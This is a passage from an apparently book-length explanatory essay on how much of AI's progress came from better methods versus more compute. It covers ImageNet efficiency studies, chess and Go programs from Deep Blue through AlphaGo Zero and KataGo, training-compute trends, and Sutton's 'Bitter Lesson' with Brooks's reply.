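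Other choices made the gain look smaller. Hernandez and Brown barely tuned the newer networks for AlexNet's accuracy, which is far below what those networks were meant to achieve. The comparison also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods. Scaling up those methods to reach the same accuracy might have taken an enormous amount of compute, or might never have worked. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown thought the factor of 44 could strongly underestimate progress.

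The 44-fold gain from better methods exceeded the 11-fold improvement that Moore's law predicted for chips over the same seven years. But laboratories also bought many more chips, and by 2018 the largest training runs in AI used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012. The 44-fold and 11-fold figures concern the cost of matching an old result, and they don't measure how much methods contributed to the higher accuracy of newer networks.

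### Dividing the credit for higher accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to answer that question without training any networks. They collected the accuracy, compute, number of training pictures and publication year of more than 100 published systems, then fitted a formula to them. It predicts the share of ImageNet pictures that a network classifies correctly on its first guess:

- accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*)
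- *C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)
- *D* = 1.783 + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training pictures / 1.28 million)

Here σ is the sigmoid and ln is the natural logarithm. *C* represents effective compute and *D* represents effective data. The year terms represent better methods, which let a network get more from the same compute and data. Because the two sigmoids are multiplied, a shortage of data limits what extra compute can achieve.

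For AlexNet, the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 61 percent, close to its actual accuracy of about 63 percent. Raising the year to 2018, the compute 100-fold, or both, gives these predictions:

| | AlexNet's compute | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 61% | 71% |
| Methods of 2018 | 75% | 81% |

The methods add 14 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, while compute adds 10 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second. The Shapley values are the averages, 12 and 8, so the methods get 60 percent of the credit. In this example, each improvement adds less when it comes second because accuracy gets harder to raise as it approaches its limit.

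In the formula, an extra year adds 0.159 to *C* and doubling the compute adds 0.107, so a year of better methods has about the same effect as one and a half doublings of compute. Refitting the formula to random resamples of the data showed that better methods took an average of nine months to match one doubling, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

The shares of credit vary widely with the systems compared:

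| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no increase |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

BiT-L and ViT-e are large Google networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more. Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45 percent for compute, 45 percent for methods and 10 percent for data. A simple average of the eleven published comparisons gives 43, 41 and 17 percent, so the summary probably understates data's share. In these comparisons, methods also seem to have mattered more in the early years, when researchers were still learning to train deep networks, and compute and data more in later years.

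These shares are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu inferred the contribution of methods from whatever improvement over time compute and the number of pictures do not explain, which includes the effects of cleaner data and better tuning practices. They also report that quite different settings of the formula fit the data almost equally well. They assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few early systems to estimate a changing one.

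Their estimate of nine months is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute this partly to Hernandez and Brown's easy accuracy target, but by their own formula the target cannot explain most of the difference. The formula gives 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent, about AlexNet's level, and 5.4 months for 84 percent. Nearly all of the tenfold variation they warn about comes from the drop to 0.7 months at 88 percent.

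The two studies also used different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet, and used results as originally published, whereas Hernandez and Brown retrained most of theirs with standard settings. The studies do not contradict each other, since Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls within Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months. Both indicate that efficiency gains from better methods outpaced Moore's law, though at the slow end of the interval the two rates would be about equal.

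### Does the layout matter at large scale?

The benefit of better methods for image recognition can depend on the size of the network, although in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula a year of better methods is worth the same multiple of compute for small networks as for large ones. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and uses attention to combine information across them. It outperformed convolutional networks when the training set was very large. But when Karpathy shrank a Vision Transformer to the size of the 1989 digit reader, it did worse than the convolutional network.

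The likely reason is inductive bias, the assumptions built into a network's layout before training. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that the same features matter everywhere in an image. A small network then does not have to learn these facts from its examples. With enough pictures, a network without these assumptions can learn the same facts, and it may also learn patterns that the assumptions would have made harder to represent.

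*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) tested how little structure a successful image network needs. Instead of attention or the usual stack of convolutional layers, its network, the Mixer, uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), ordinary networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The Mixer cuts the picture into patches and describes each with a list of numbers, giving a table with one row per patch and one column per feature. One small MLP processes each column, combining information from different parts of the picture. Another processes each row, combining the features of a single patch. The network repeats these two steps many times.

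The Mixer's results depended heavily on data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, a large version was less accurate than a smaller one, at 72 percent against 76 percent. Training first on 14 million pictures raised the large version to 84 percent. The largest Mixer, trained first on 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, reached 88 percent, within a point of a comparable Vision Transformer. Tolstikhin and colleagues concluded that convolution and attention are each sufficient for good results but that neither is necessary.

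The Mixer has more built-in structure than the phrase "all-MLP" suggests. The survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift* (2021) describes how it shares one set of weights among all columns and another among all rows. Applying the same weights to every patch is a form of the weight sharing in the 1989 digit reader. The Mixer also uses residual connections and normalization, so its success does not show that a 1960s design needed only more data.

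*Scaling MLPs* (2023) went further and removed the patches. Its networks take in the whole picture as one list of pixels, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, so scrambling the pixels the same way in every picture would make no difference. After training on about 12 million pictures, the best of these networks got 95 percent right on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. On a relabeled version of ImageNet it reached only 58 percent, roughly what AlexNet had achieved in 2012 with a tenth as many pictures.

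*Scaling MLPs* concludes that scale can make up for a poor layout, and the CIFAR-10 result supports this. The ImageNet result shows how much scale that can take. For a given amount of compute, the networks did best when more of it went to additional examples and less to additional weights, as one would expect if they had to learn from pictures what convolution builds in. Even these networks had residual connections and normalization, and backpropagation trained every layer.

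Well-designed networks differ little in accuracy at large scale, when all have ample data. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures and matched Vision Transformers that had used similar amounts of compute. The choice of network had mattered more with only 7,291 digits, where using convolution instead of an ordinary network removed more than a third of the errors.

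### ImageNet's standing today

The ImageNet competition ended in 2017, when the winning entry's top-5 error was 2.3 percent. Karpathy had tested himself on a sample of the pictures in 2014, and his error was 5.1 percent. Researchers then concentrated on the harder measure, accuracy on the first guess. It passed 90 percent in 2021 and reached about 91 percent by 2023, mostly with networks also trained on billions of other pictures.

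Those last points are hard to interpret because ImageNet's labels contain mistakes. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6 percent of the labels in its standard test set were wrong. Many photographs also show several objects, but only one answer counts as correct. A network can therefore gain points by learning the labelers' habits, and it could score 100 percent only by reproducing their errors.

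Image recognition has also come to depend less on labeled collections. In 2021 OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP matched ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, about 76 percent, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.3 million labeled examples. Researchers still use ImageNet to compare training methods without using much compute, but its scores no longer distinguish the strongest AI systems, which people now use to answer open-ended questions about pictures.

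## Chess and Go programs

An image-recognition network uses nearly all its computing power in training and little to classify each picture. A game program can also use computing power on every move, to examine how the game might continue. Until the 2010s, chess and Go programs used most of their computing power this way. Researchers can therefore use the two games to measure the benefit of faster machines during learning separately from the benefit during play.

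The Elo rating is also a convenient measure of playing strength. A player with a 200-point lead should score about three points in every four games, counting a draw as half a point. A 400-point lead raises this to ten points in every eleven games.

### Why search won chess and failed at Go

Traditional chess programs use minimax search. The program goes through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers and so on to a certain depth, and scores the positions at the end. It then works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. Suppose move A allows replies that lead to scores of −2 and +3, and move B allows replies that lead to 0 and +1. The program plays B, because the opponent would answer A with the reply worth −2 and B with the reply worth 0.

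A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work. If the program examines B first and finds that it guarantees at least 0, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −2, without looking at the other reply. At best, pruning reduces the number of positions to about the square root of the full number. A chess player has about 37 legal moves per turn, so in this best case looking one level deeper multiplies the work by about √37, or 6. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that Levy and Newborn estimated the same factor for real chess programs. In experiments with the program Belle in the 1970s, each extra level added about 200 Elo points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that.

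IBM's Deep Blue used this approach with hundreds of special-purpose chips, which examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It also relied on human knowledge, because people had written its scoring function. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) argues that the chess skill of the people who wrote such functions came to limit programs of this type.

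In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012), a player has about 200 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 57 turns in chess. By the square-root rule, searching one more level takes 14 times as much work. A computer a thousand times as fast could look almost four levels further ahead in chess but fewer than three in Go.

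The lack of a good scoring function was probably the greater obstacle in Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a useful first estimate, since a player who has lost a queen for nothing is usually losing. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value may depend on whether its group survives a fight a hundred moves later. Gelly and colleagues report that the best handwritten scoring functions judged positions at a beginner's level. With such a function, a deeper search mostly finds more positions that the program wrongly scores as good.

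### From Zobrist's program to random games

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition at the University of Wisconsin. The program estimated territory by spreading influence from each stone to the points around it, positive for one color and negative for the other, and adding up the results. Later programmers added patterns, rules of thumb and small searches for captures. Like expert systems, the resulting programs handled many specific situations well but played poorly overall, and faster computers barely helped them. The program that won the 1994 world computer championship then lost all three of its games against young human players, despite starting each with a 15-stone advantage.

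In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no handwritten scoring function. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counts the wins. In each round, the program follows the most promising moves through its stored tree of positions, plays one of these games from the point where the tree ends, updates the win counts along the path, and adds one new position to the tree.

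The difficult part is choosing which moves to follow. A move that has lost its first few random games may still be the best one, but trying every move equally often wastes time. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule called UCT in the same year. The program picks the move with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of random games that began with the move, *w* is how many of them it won, *N* is the number of games played from the position and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has tried rarely. After 100 games and with *c* = 0.5, three moves might compare as follows:

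| Move | Won / played | Share won | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 / 80 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| B | 8 / 15 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| C | 2 / 5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record. If C loses, its total drops to 0.77 and the program tries B. As the counts grow, the bonuses shrink and most games go to the move that wins most often. Gelly and colleagues note that, given enough time, UCT finds the best move.

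Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan, and a difference of one rank is worth about one stone of advantage. Gelly and colleagues report that programs on the full board rose from weak kyu ranks in 2006 to strong amateur dan ranks by 2012. On the small 9-by-9 board, they reached professional level. In 2013 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone advantage, but the next year it lost an even match to a strong amateur.

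The new method also let programs benefit from faster computers. Grace cites experiments in which doubling the computing power of such programs added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65 percent of its games against a copy with half the computing power. The handwritten programs had gained almost nothing from extra speed, so much of the improvement after 2006 required both the new method and faster computers.

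### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two convolutional networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then had it play against itself and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The value network estimates which side will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on the results of games the policy network played against itself.

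These networks addressed the two problems that ordinary search could not solve. The policy network let the search ignore most of the 200 legal moves, and the value network provided the missing score. AlphaGo combined this score with the results of quick games played to the end. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

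### AlphaGo Zero

The next version learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes in the stones on the board and the recent moves, and outputs move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network uses convolution, residual connections, batch normalization and rectified units, all of which came from image recognition.

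The search no longer plays quick games to the end. At each position, it picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average of the network's estimates for the positions reached through that move, and *P* is the probability the network gave it. As before, *n* counts the visits to the move and *N* the visits to all moves from the position. With *c* = 1 and 100 visits so far, an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 1, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.01. The search will probably try the first soon and may never try the second.

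Training begins with random weights and repeats a cycle. The program plays against itself, searching through 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. For every position it stores how the search divided its visits (π) and who eventually won (*z*). Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term makes *v* a better forecast of the winner. The second pulls the network's probabilities toward the choices of the search. If the network gave an opening move a probability of 30 percent and the search made 1,000 of its 1,600 visits to it, training raises the 30 percent toward 62.5. A search usually plays better than the network that guides it, so the network keeps getting a stronger example to copy. Once improved, it makes the next search stronger as well.

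A first version trained for three days on 4.9 million games. It overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and then won a match against it by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the versions in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Version | Elo | Hardware while playing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
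| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | not stated |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some handmade features. The last row describes a player that doesn't search and plays the move its network gives the highest probability. It is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 processors, so the trained network had learned much of what earlier programs found by searching. Adding search to this network raised its rating by more than 2,100 points.

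Silver and colleagues also separated the effect of the network's layout from that of the training procedure. They trained four designs on the same self-play games, with or without residual connections and with the policy and value networks either joined or separate, and combined each design with the same search. Residual connections added over 600 Elo points, and joining the two networks added about another 600.

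Architecture produced these large gains, since the games and thinking time were the same for all four, but the gains did not come entirely from better design. The residual network had 20 blocks of layers, compared with 12 layers in AlphaGo Lee's networks, so it needed more computing for each training position. Part of the joint network's gain came from speed, because one network had to run at each position instead of two.

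Self-play could replace human data. A network with the same architecture, trained on human games, was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training. With self-play, a laboratory could use computing power to produce its own training examples.

### The cost of AlphaGo Zero's training

DeepMind (2017) credited AlphaGo's growing efficiency to "hardware gains and more recently algorithmic advances". Its chart shows the chips' power ratings falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and to a small fraction of that for the last two versions. If we count only the hardware used in play, better methods seem to explain nearly all the gains after 2016. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, by contrast, credits computing power for the success of both chess and Go programs.

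Including training compute changes the comparison. DeepMind published no total for AlphaGo Zero's training compute, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The larger network has 80 main convolutional layers with about 590,000 weights each, and it applies them at all 361 points of the board, which takes about 34 billion operations per position. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 positions a move, 29 million games come to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's finding that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold after AlexNet implies a similar figure for AlphaGo Zero, about 1.4 × 10²³. Adjusting the weights took a number of operations equal to only about 0.2 percent of my estimate.

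 Nearly all the computing went into playing the games that supplied the training examples.

Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaGo Lee took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training would have taken more than 100 times as much. The three-day version, which had a smaller network and played fewer games, comes to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, more than ten times as much as AlphaGo Lee. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but AlphaGo Zero clearly needed far more computing for training than AlphaGo Lee, though it used only a twelfth as many TPUs during a game.

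### KataGo

AlphaGo Zero's method could work with much less compute. DeepMind extended it to chess and the Japanese game shogi under the name AlphaZero, and Facebook then built a copy for Go, ELF OpenGo, which took about 74 years of graphics-processor time to train. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which took 1.4 years on the same kind of chip, about 50 times less. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both searched the same number of positions per move.

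KataGo also learns only from playing against itself. Wu measured the main changes by removing them one at a time in training runs of about two days:

| Change | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves, to finish more games | 1.37× |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving failed tries out of the training examples | 1.25× |
| Giving the network summaries of the whole board | 1.60× |
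| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65× |
| Input features and small shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55× |

Predicting ownership illustrates why such changes help. A game has about 200 moves but only one result, so if a network loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't identify that corner. If the network also has to predict the owner of every point, its largest errors occur there.

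The six factors multiply to about 9, which leaves more than a fivefold saving unexplained. Wu suspects that 9 is too low because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remainder to differences in implementation. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it during training, which the ablations did not test. The last two changes in the table, which Wu counts as specific to Go, together account for a factor of 2.6, so knowledge of the game still reduced the computing needed, even though AlphaGo Zero had succeeded without it.

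According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later and stronger KataGo networks trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one graphics processor, about 30 times as long as the original KataGo network.

### Old and new chess programs on the same machines

In a 2013 study, Grace looked for similar evidence in several fields, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulations. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, which would make algorithms responsible for a third to a half of the total. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of that from hardware.

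The evidence for these shares is thin, and Grace calls the study a collection of first glances. For example, when a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers in 2008, the average program gained 120 points, but a much stronger program joined the list at the same time. Some of the other examples came from people who wanted to show how fast their field was improving. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence". Grace's study also predates the neural networks that transformed both games.

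Running programs from different decades on the same machine gives more direct evidence. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke slowed down the chess program Stockfish and estimated that on a 486 processor from 1994 it would play as well as Deep Blue. On an ordinary PC of about that speed, Stockfish examines some 6,000 positions a second, tens of thousands of times fewer than Deep Blue did. Better methods had therefore made up for much slower hardware. A programmer in 1994 still might not have been able to write Stockfish, because its developers test proposed changes by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games.

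*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reverses the experiment. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern server, drawing 18 and losing the rest. A second comparison used Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021.

| Programs compared | Hardware speedup over the period | Extra compute the old program needs to match the new one | Share of the Elo gap closed by hardware |
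|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 8× | 32× | 50% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | about 200× | about 800× | 23% |

Hardware about 200 times as fast gave Rebel only 274 points of the 1,215-point gap. According to the post, hardware's share fell because of diminishing returns to speed. In another program, Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Frequent draws between strong programs also compress the ratings at the top.

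Much of the difference between 50 and 23 percent disappears if one counts doublings of compute instead of Elo points. Between the two versions of Stockfish, hardware supplied three doublings and better methods the equivalent of five, so hardware's share is 38 percent. Between Rebel and Stockfish 13, the figures are about 7.6 and 9.6, which makes hardware's share 44 percent. Hardware contributed substantially in both cases, but methods contributed somewhat more.

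### Learned evaluation in chess

AlphaZero brought self-taught networks to chess in 2017. In a 100-game match against Stockfish it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero's search was more selective, but it did not necessarily use less computing, because a network of its size takes about 3 billion operations to judge one chess position, far more than Stockfish's handwritten scoring function needed.

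That cost makes neural programs less suited to old machines. hippke found that they lose more strength on slow hardware than classical programs do.

Stockfish later replaced its handwritten scoring of positions with a small neural network designed to run quickly, but kept alpha-beta search, the kind Deep Blue used. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list with Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open program modeled on AlphaZero, at 3,444.

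### Exchanging search for training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones used Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then matched saved versions of them against one another.

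In the range where strength was rising, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. On the 9-by-9 board, ten times as much training also allowed a program to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, for example by examining about four positions per move instead of 64. Jones was surprised that training could substitute for search so easily, and suggested that the ratio arises because search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

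If the rate for Hex also held for Go, the extra training behind even the three-day AlphaGo Zero could have let it play on a twelfth as many chips. Nobody has shown that it does, and a 9-by-9 Hex board is a much smaller problem. Still, the drop from 48 TPUs to four is weak evidence for better algorithms, since more training could also have produced it. The test of the four networks does rule out training compute as the only cause of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

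Some recent chess programs replace almost all search with a network's learned judgment. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented a network with 270 million weights that evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best one, without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which many described as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses the word "master" instead, because the program was rated only 2,299 in a tournament against other chess programs.

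These programs need little computing to choose a move because they learned from searches that other programs had already done. DeepMind's network learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching. *Beyond Search-Imitation* starts from a stronger network, which the Leela project built and which learned to copy the choices of a tree search in games of self-play.

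## The case that computing power did most of the work

Chess and Go programs became much stronger whenever their builders found a way to use more computing power, either during play or in training. A broader claim is that the same holds for AI as a whole, and that computing power explains most of the progress from the perceptron to today's systems. The simplest evidence is the growth of training compute.

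### Seventy doublings

Epoch AI estimates that training the Mark I perceptron took about 7 × 10⁵ FLOP and that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is nearly 70 doublings in 68 years. The starting point is uncertain, since Epoch AI's figure for another Cornell perceptron, from 1960, is a thousand times as high. Starting there would remove ten of the doublings.

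The growth rate of computing power changed over time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fits trends to more than 100 milestone systems, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the rate for the leading language models since then.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | All but the largest | 5.7 months |
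| Late 2015 to 2022 | The largest, starting with AlphaGo | 9.9 months |
| 2020 to 2026 | Leading language models | 5.2 months |

The growth rates depend on which systems and years one picks. OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while a later analysis found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the largest systems form a separate trend. The acceleration around 2010 is much clearer. Until then, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law. If it had kept that pace, it would have reached about 10¹⁷ FLOP by 2025, less than AlexNet used in 2012.

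Faster chips explain only part of the later growth. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Measured in doublings, cheaper computing supplied roughly a quarter of the growth in compute and larger budgets supplied the rest. Some of the extra money paid for longer training runs, which account for about a third of the increase since 2018, by Epoch AI's estimate.

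Companies raised their training budgets after deep learning had started to work, which weakens the case for compute a little. Some of the growth in compute is therefore an effect of better methods, though a statistical comparison would count all of it as a separate cause.

Grok 4 is also a reason not to treat compute as a measure of quality. Its training run is the largest known to Epoch AI, although the fivefold trend implies that the biggest runs of 2026 are several times larger. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked the other laboratories' improvements in method.

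### A supercomputer from 1969

Suppose researchers in 1969, the year of *Perceptrons*, had had the designs and training data of later networks. The fastest computer of that year, the CDC 7600, ran at about 10 million floating-point operations a second on real programs. Dividing the training compute of later systems by that speed gives the training times below. Most of the compute figures are from Epoch AI, and the lower one for the digit reader is calculated using the rule of six operations per connection per example.

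| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the 1969 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation experiments (1986) | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 1 minute |
| LeCun's zip-code digit reader (1989) | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10¹² | 2 hours to 2 days |
| TD-Gammon, a backgammon program (1992) | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 3 weeks |
| LSTM (1997) | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 5 weeks |
| Neural language model from Montreal (2000) | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 20 years |
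| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1,500 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 billion years |

The lower estimate of the computation needed to train the digit reader is more plausible. The actual training in 1989 took three days on a Sun workstation. At the higher estimate, the workstation would have averaged nearly six million operations a second, probably more than it could sustain. At the lower estimate it averaged about 250,000, so the CDC 7600, the supercomputer of 1969, was some 40 times as fast. The CDC 7600's speed is also uncertain, but even at its peak of about 36 million operations a second, it would have taken 400 years to train AlexNet.

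The hardware of 1969 could have handled everything in the first four rows, at least for a laboratory with a supercomputer to itself. Researchers lacked the method and the data. Amari had proposed gradient descent for every layer in 1967, but nobody had combined it with convolution, and nobody had thousands of scanned and labeled digits. The times in the table cover only the final training run, and LeCun's team must have tried many designs first. A hundred trial runs would have occupied the 1969 machine for at least a week, which would have been expensive but possible.

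The CDC 7600 could not have trained AlexNet, because its memory held roughly half a million numbers and AlexNet has 60 million weights. Even if researchers in 1969 had known all the methods that cut the computation needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy 44-fold by 2019, the training would still have taken 34 years.

Computing speed stopped being the barrier before AlexNet appeared in 2012. In 1997 ASCI Red, a US government supercomputer built to simulate nuclear weapons, ran at about 10¹² operations a second. If it could have sustained that speed, it would have done AlexNet's arithmetic in under six days. By then the obstacles were the price of computing and the lack of training pictures. ImageNet also depended on cheap computers, because its pictures came from the web and its labels from people working online.

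### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for the importance of compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error). *The Bitter Lesson* draws on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they improve their programs by adding what they know about the problem. This helps for a while, but over slightly longer than a typical project, much more computing becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake the ones built on human knowledge.

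The essay gives four cases. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a US government competition for speech recognition in the 1970s, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and other shapes they had chosen, then abandoned these features for deep networks.

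Sutton argues in the essay that researchers should work on algorithms that keep improving as computation grows, although people often cite it as saying that algorithms do not matter. He names two kinds, search and learning, and both had to be invented. Monte Carlo tree search was a new algorithm, and without it faster computers had hardly helped Go programs. The perceptron was also a general learning method, but with its features fixed it could make little use of more computing power. The essay does not imply that the perceptron would have succeeded on a modern machine, and Sutton does not try to measure how much of the progress came from computing power.

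The histories of expert systems and Cyc fit the lesson well. Chess fits less neatly, because Deep Blue searched with a scoring function that people had written. In all four cases, heavy use of computing eventually won. To test the rule, the essay would also have had to include general methods that used a great deal of computing and led nowhere.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing their training data. People designed convolution, the basis of deep learning's most celebrated success, to build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this from examples would, in Brooks's view, raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network and training procedure for each problem, and they put knowledge into the labels of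 the training pictures. In one of Brooks's examples, a network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error because they know that stop signs are red. A larger set of labeled pictures might fix it, but someone would have to produce the set. Brooks argues instead for counting the total cost of a solution, including the human work.

Later experiments partly support both Sutton and Brooks. The networks in *Scaling MLPs* learned from pictures what convolution builds in, as Sutton would expect. But they needed about ten times as many pictures to do roughly as well as AlexNet, an increase of the kind Brooks predicted, though much smaller. Brooks also warned that Moore's law was slowing and that Sutton's approach would become impractical. So far, larger budgets have more than made up for the slowdown, but Sutton's explanation depends on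 the falling price of computation, which is a different cause.

Language models make the lesson harder to apply. In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel told Sutton that people use the essay to justify making these models ever larger. Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation, but pointed out that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel objected that such systems could start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is always possible in principle, but that in practice researchers get locked into that approach.

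Sutton also qualified the claim in two other remarks in the interview. He called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next. He also said that nothing in gradient descent itself makes a network do well on new kinds of problem. When networks do carry over what they have learned, he said, it is because people kept adjusting them until they did ("The researchers did it"), which is close to Brooks's view.

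### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses "hardware lottery" to describe cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it may be no better than its rivals. Computers speed up some methods more than others, and they also influence which methods researchers believe in.

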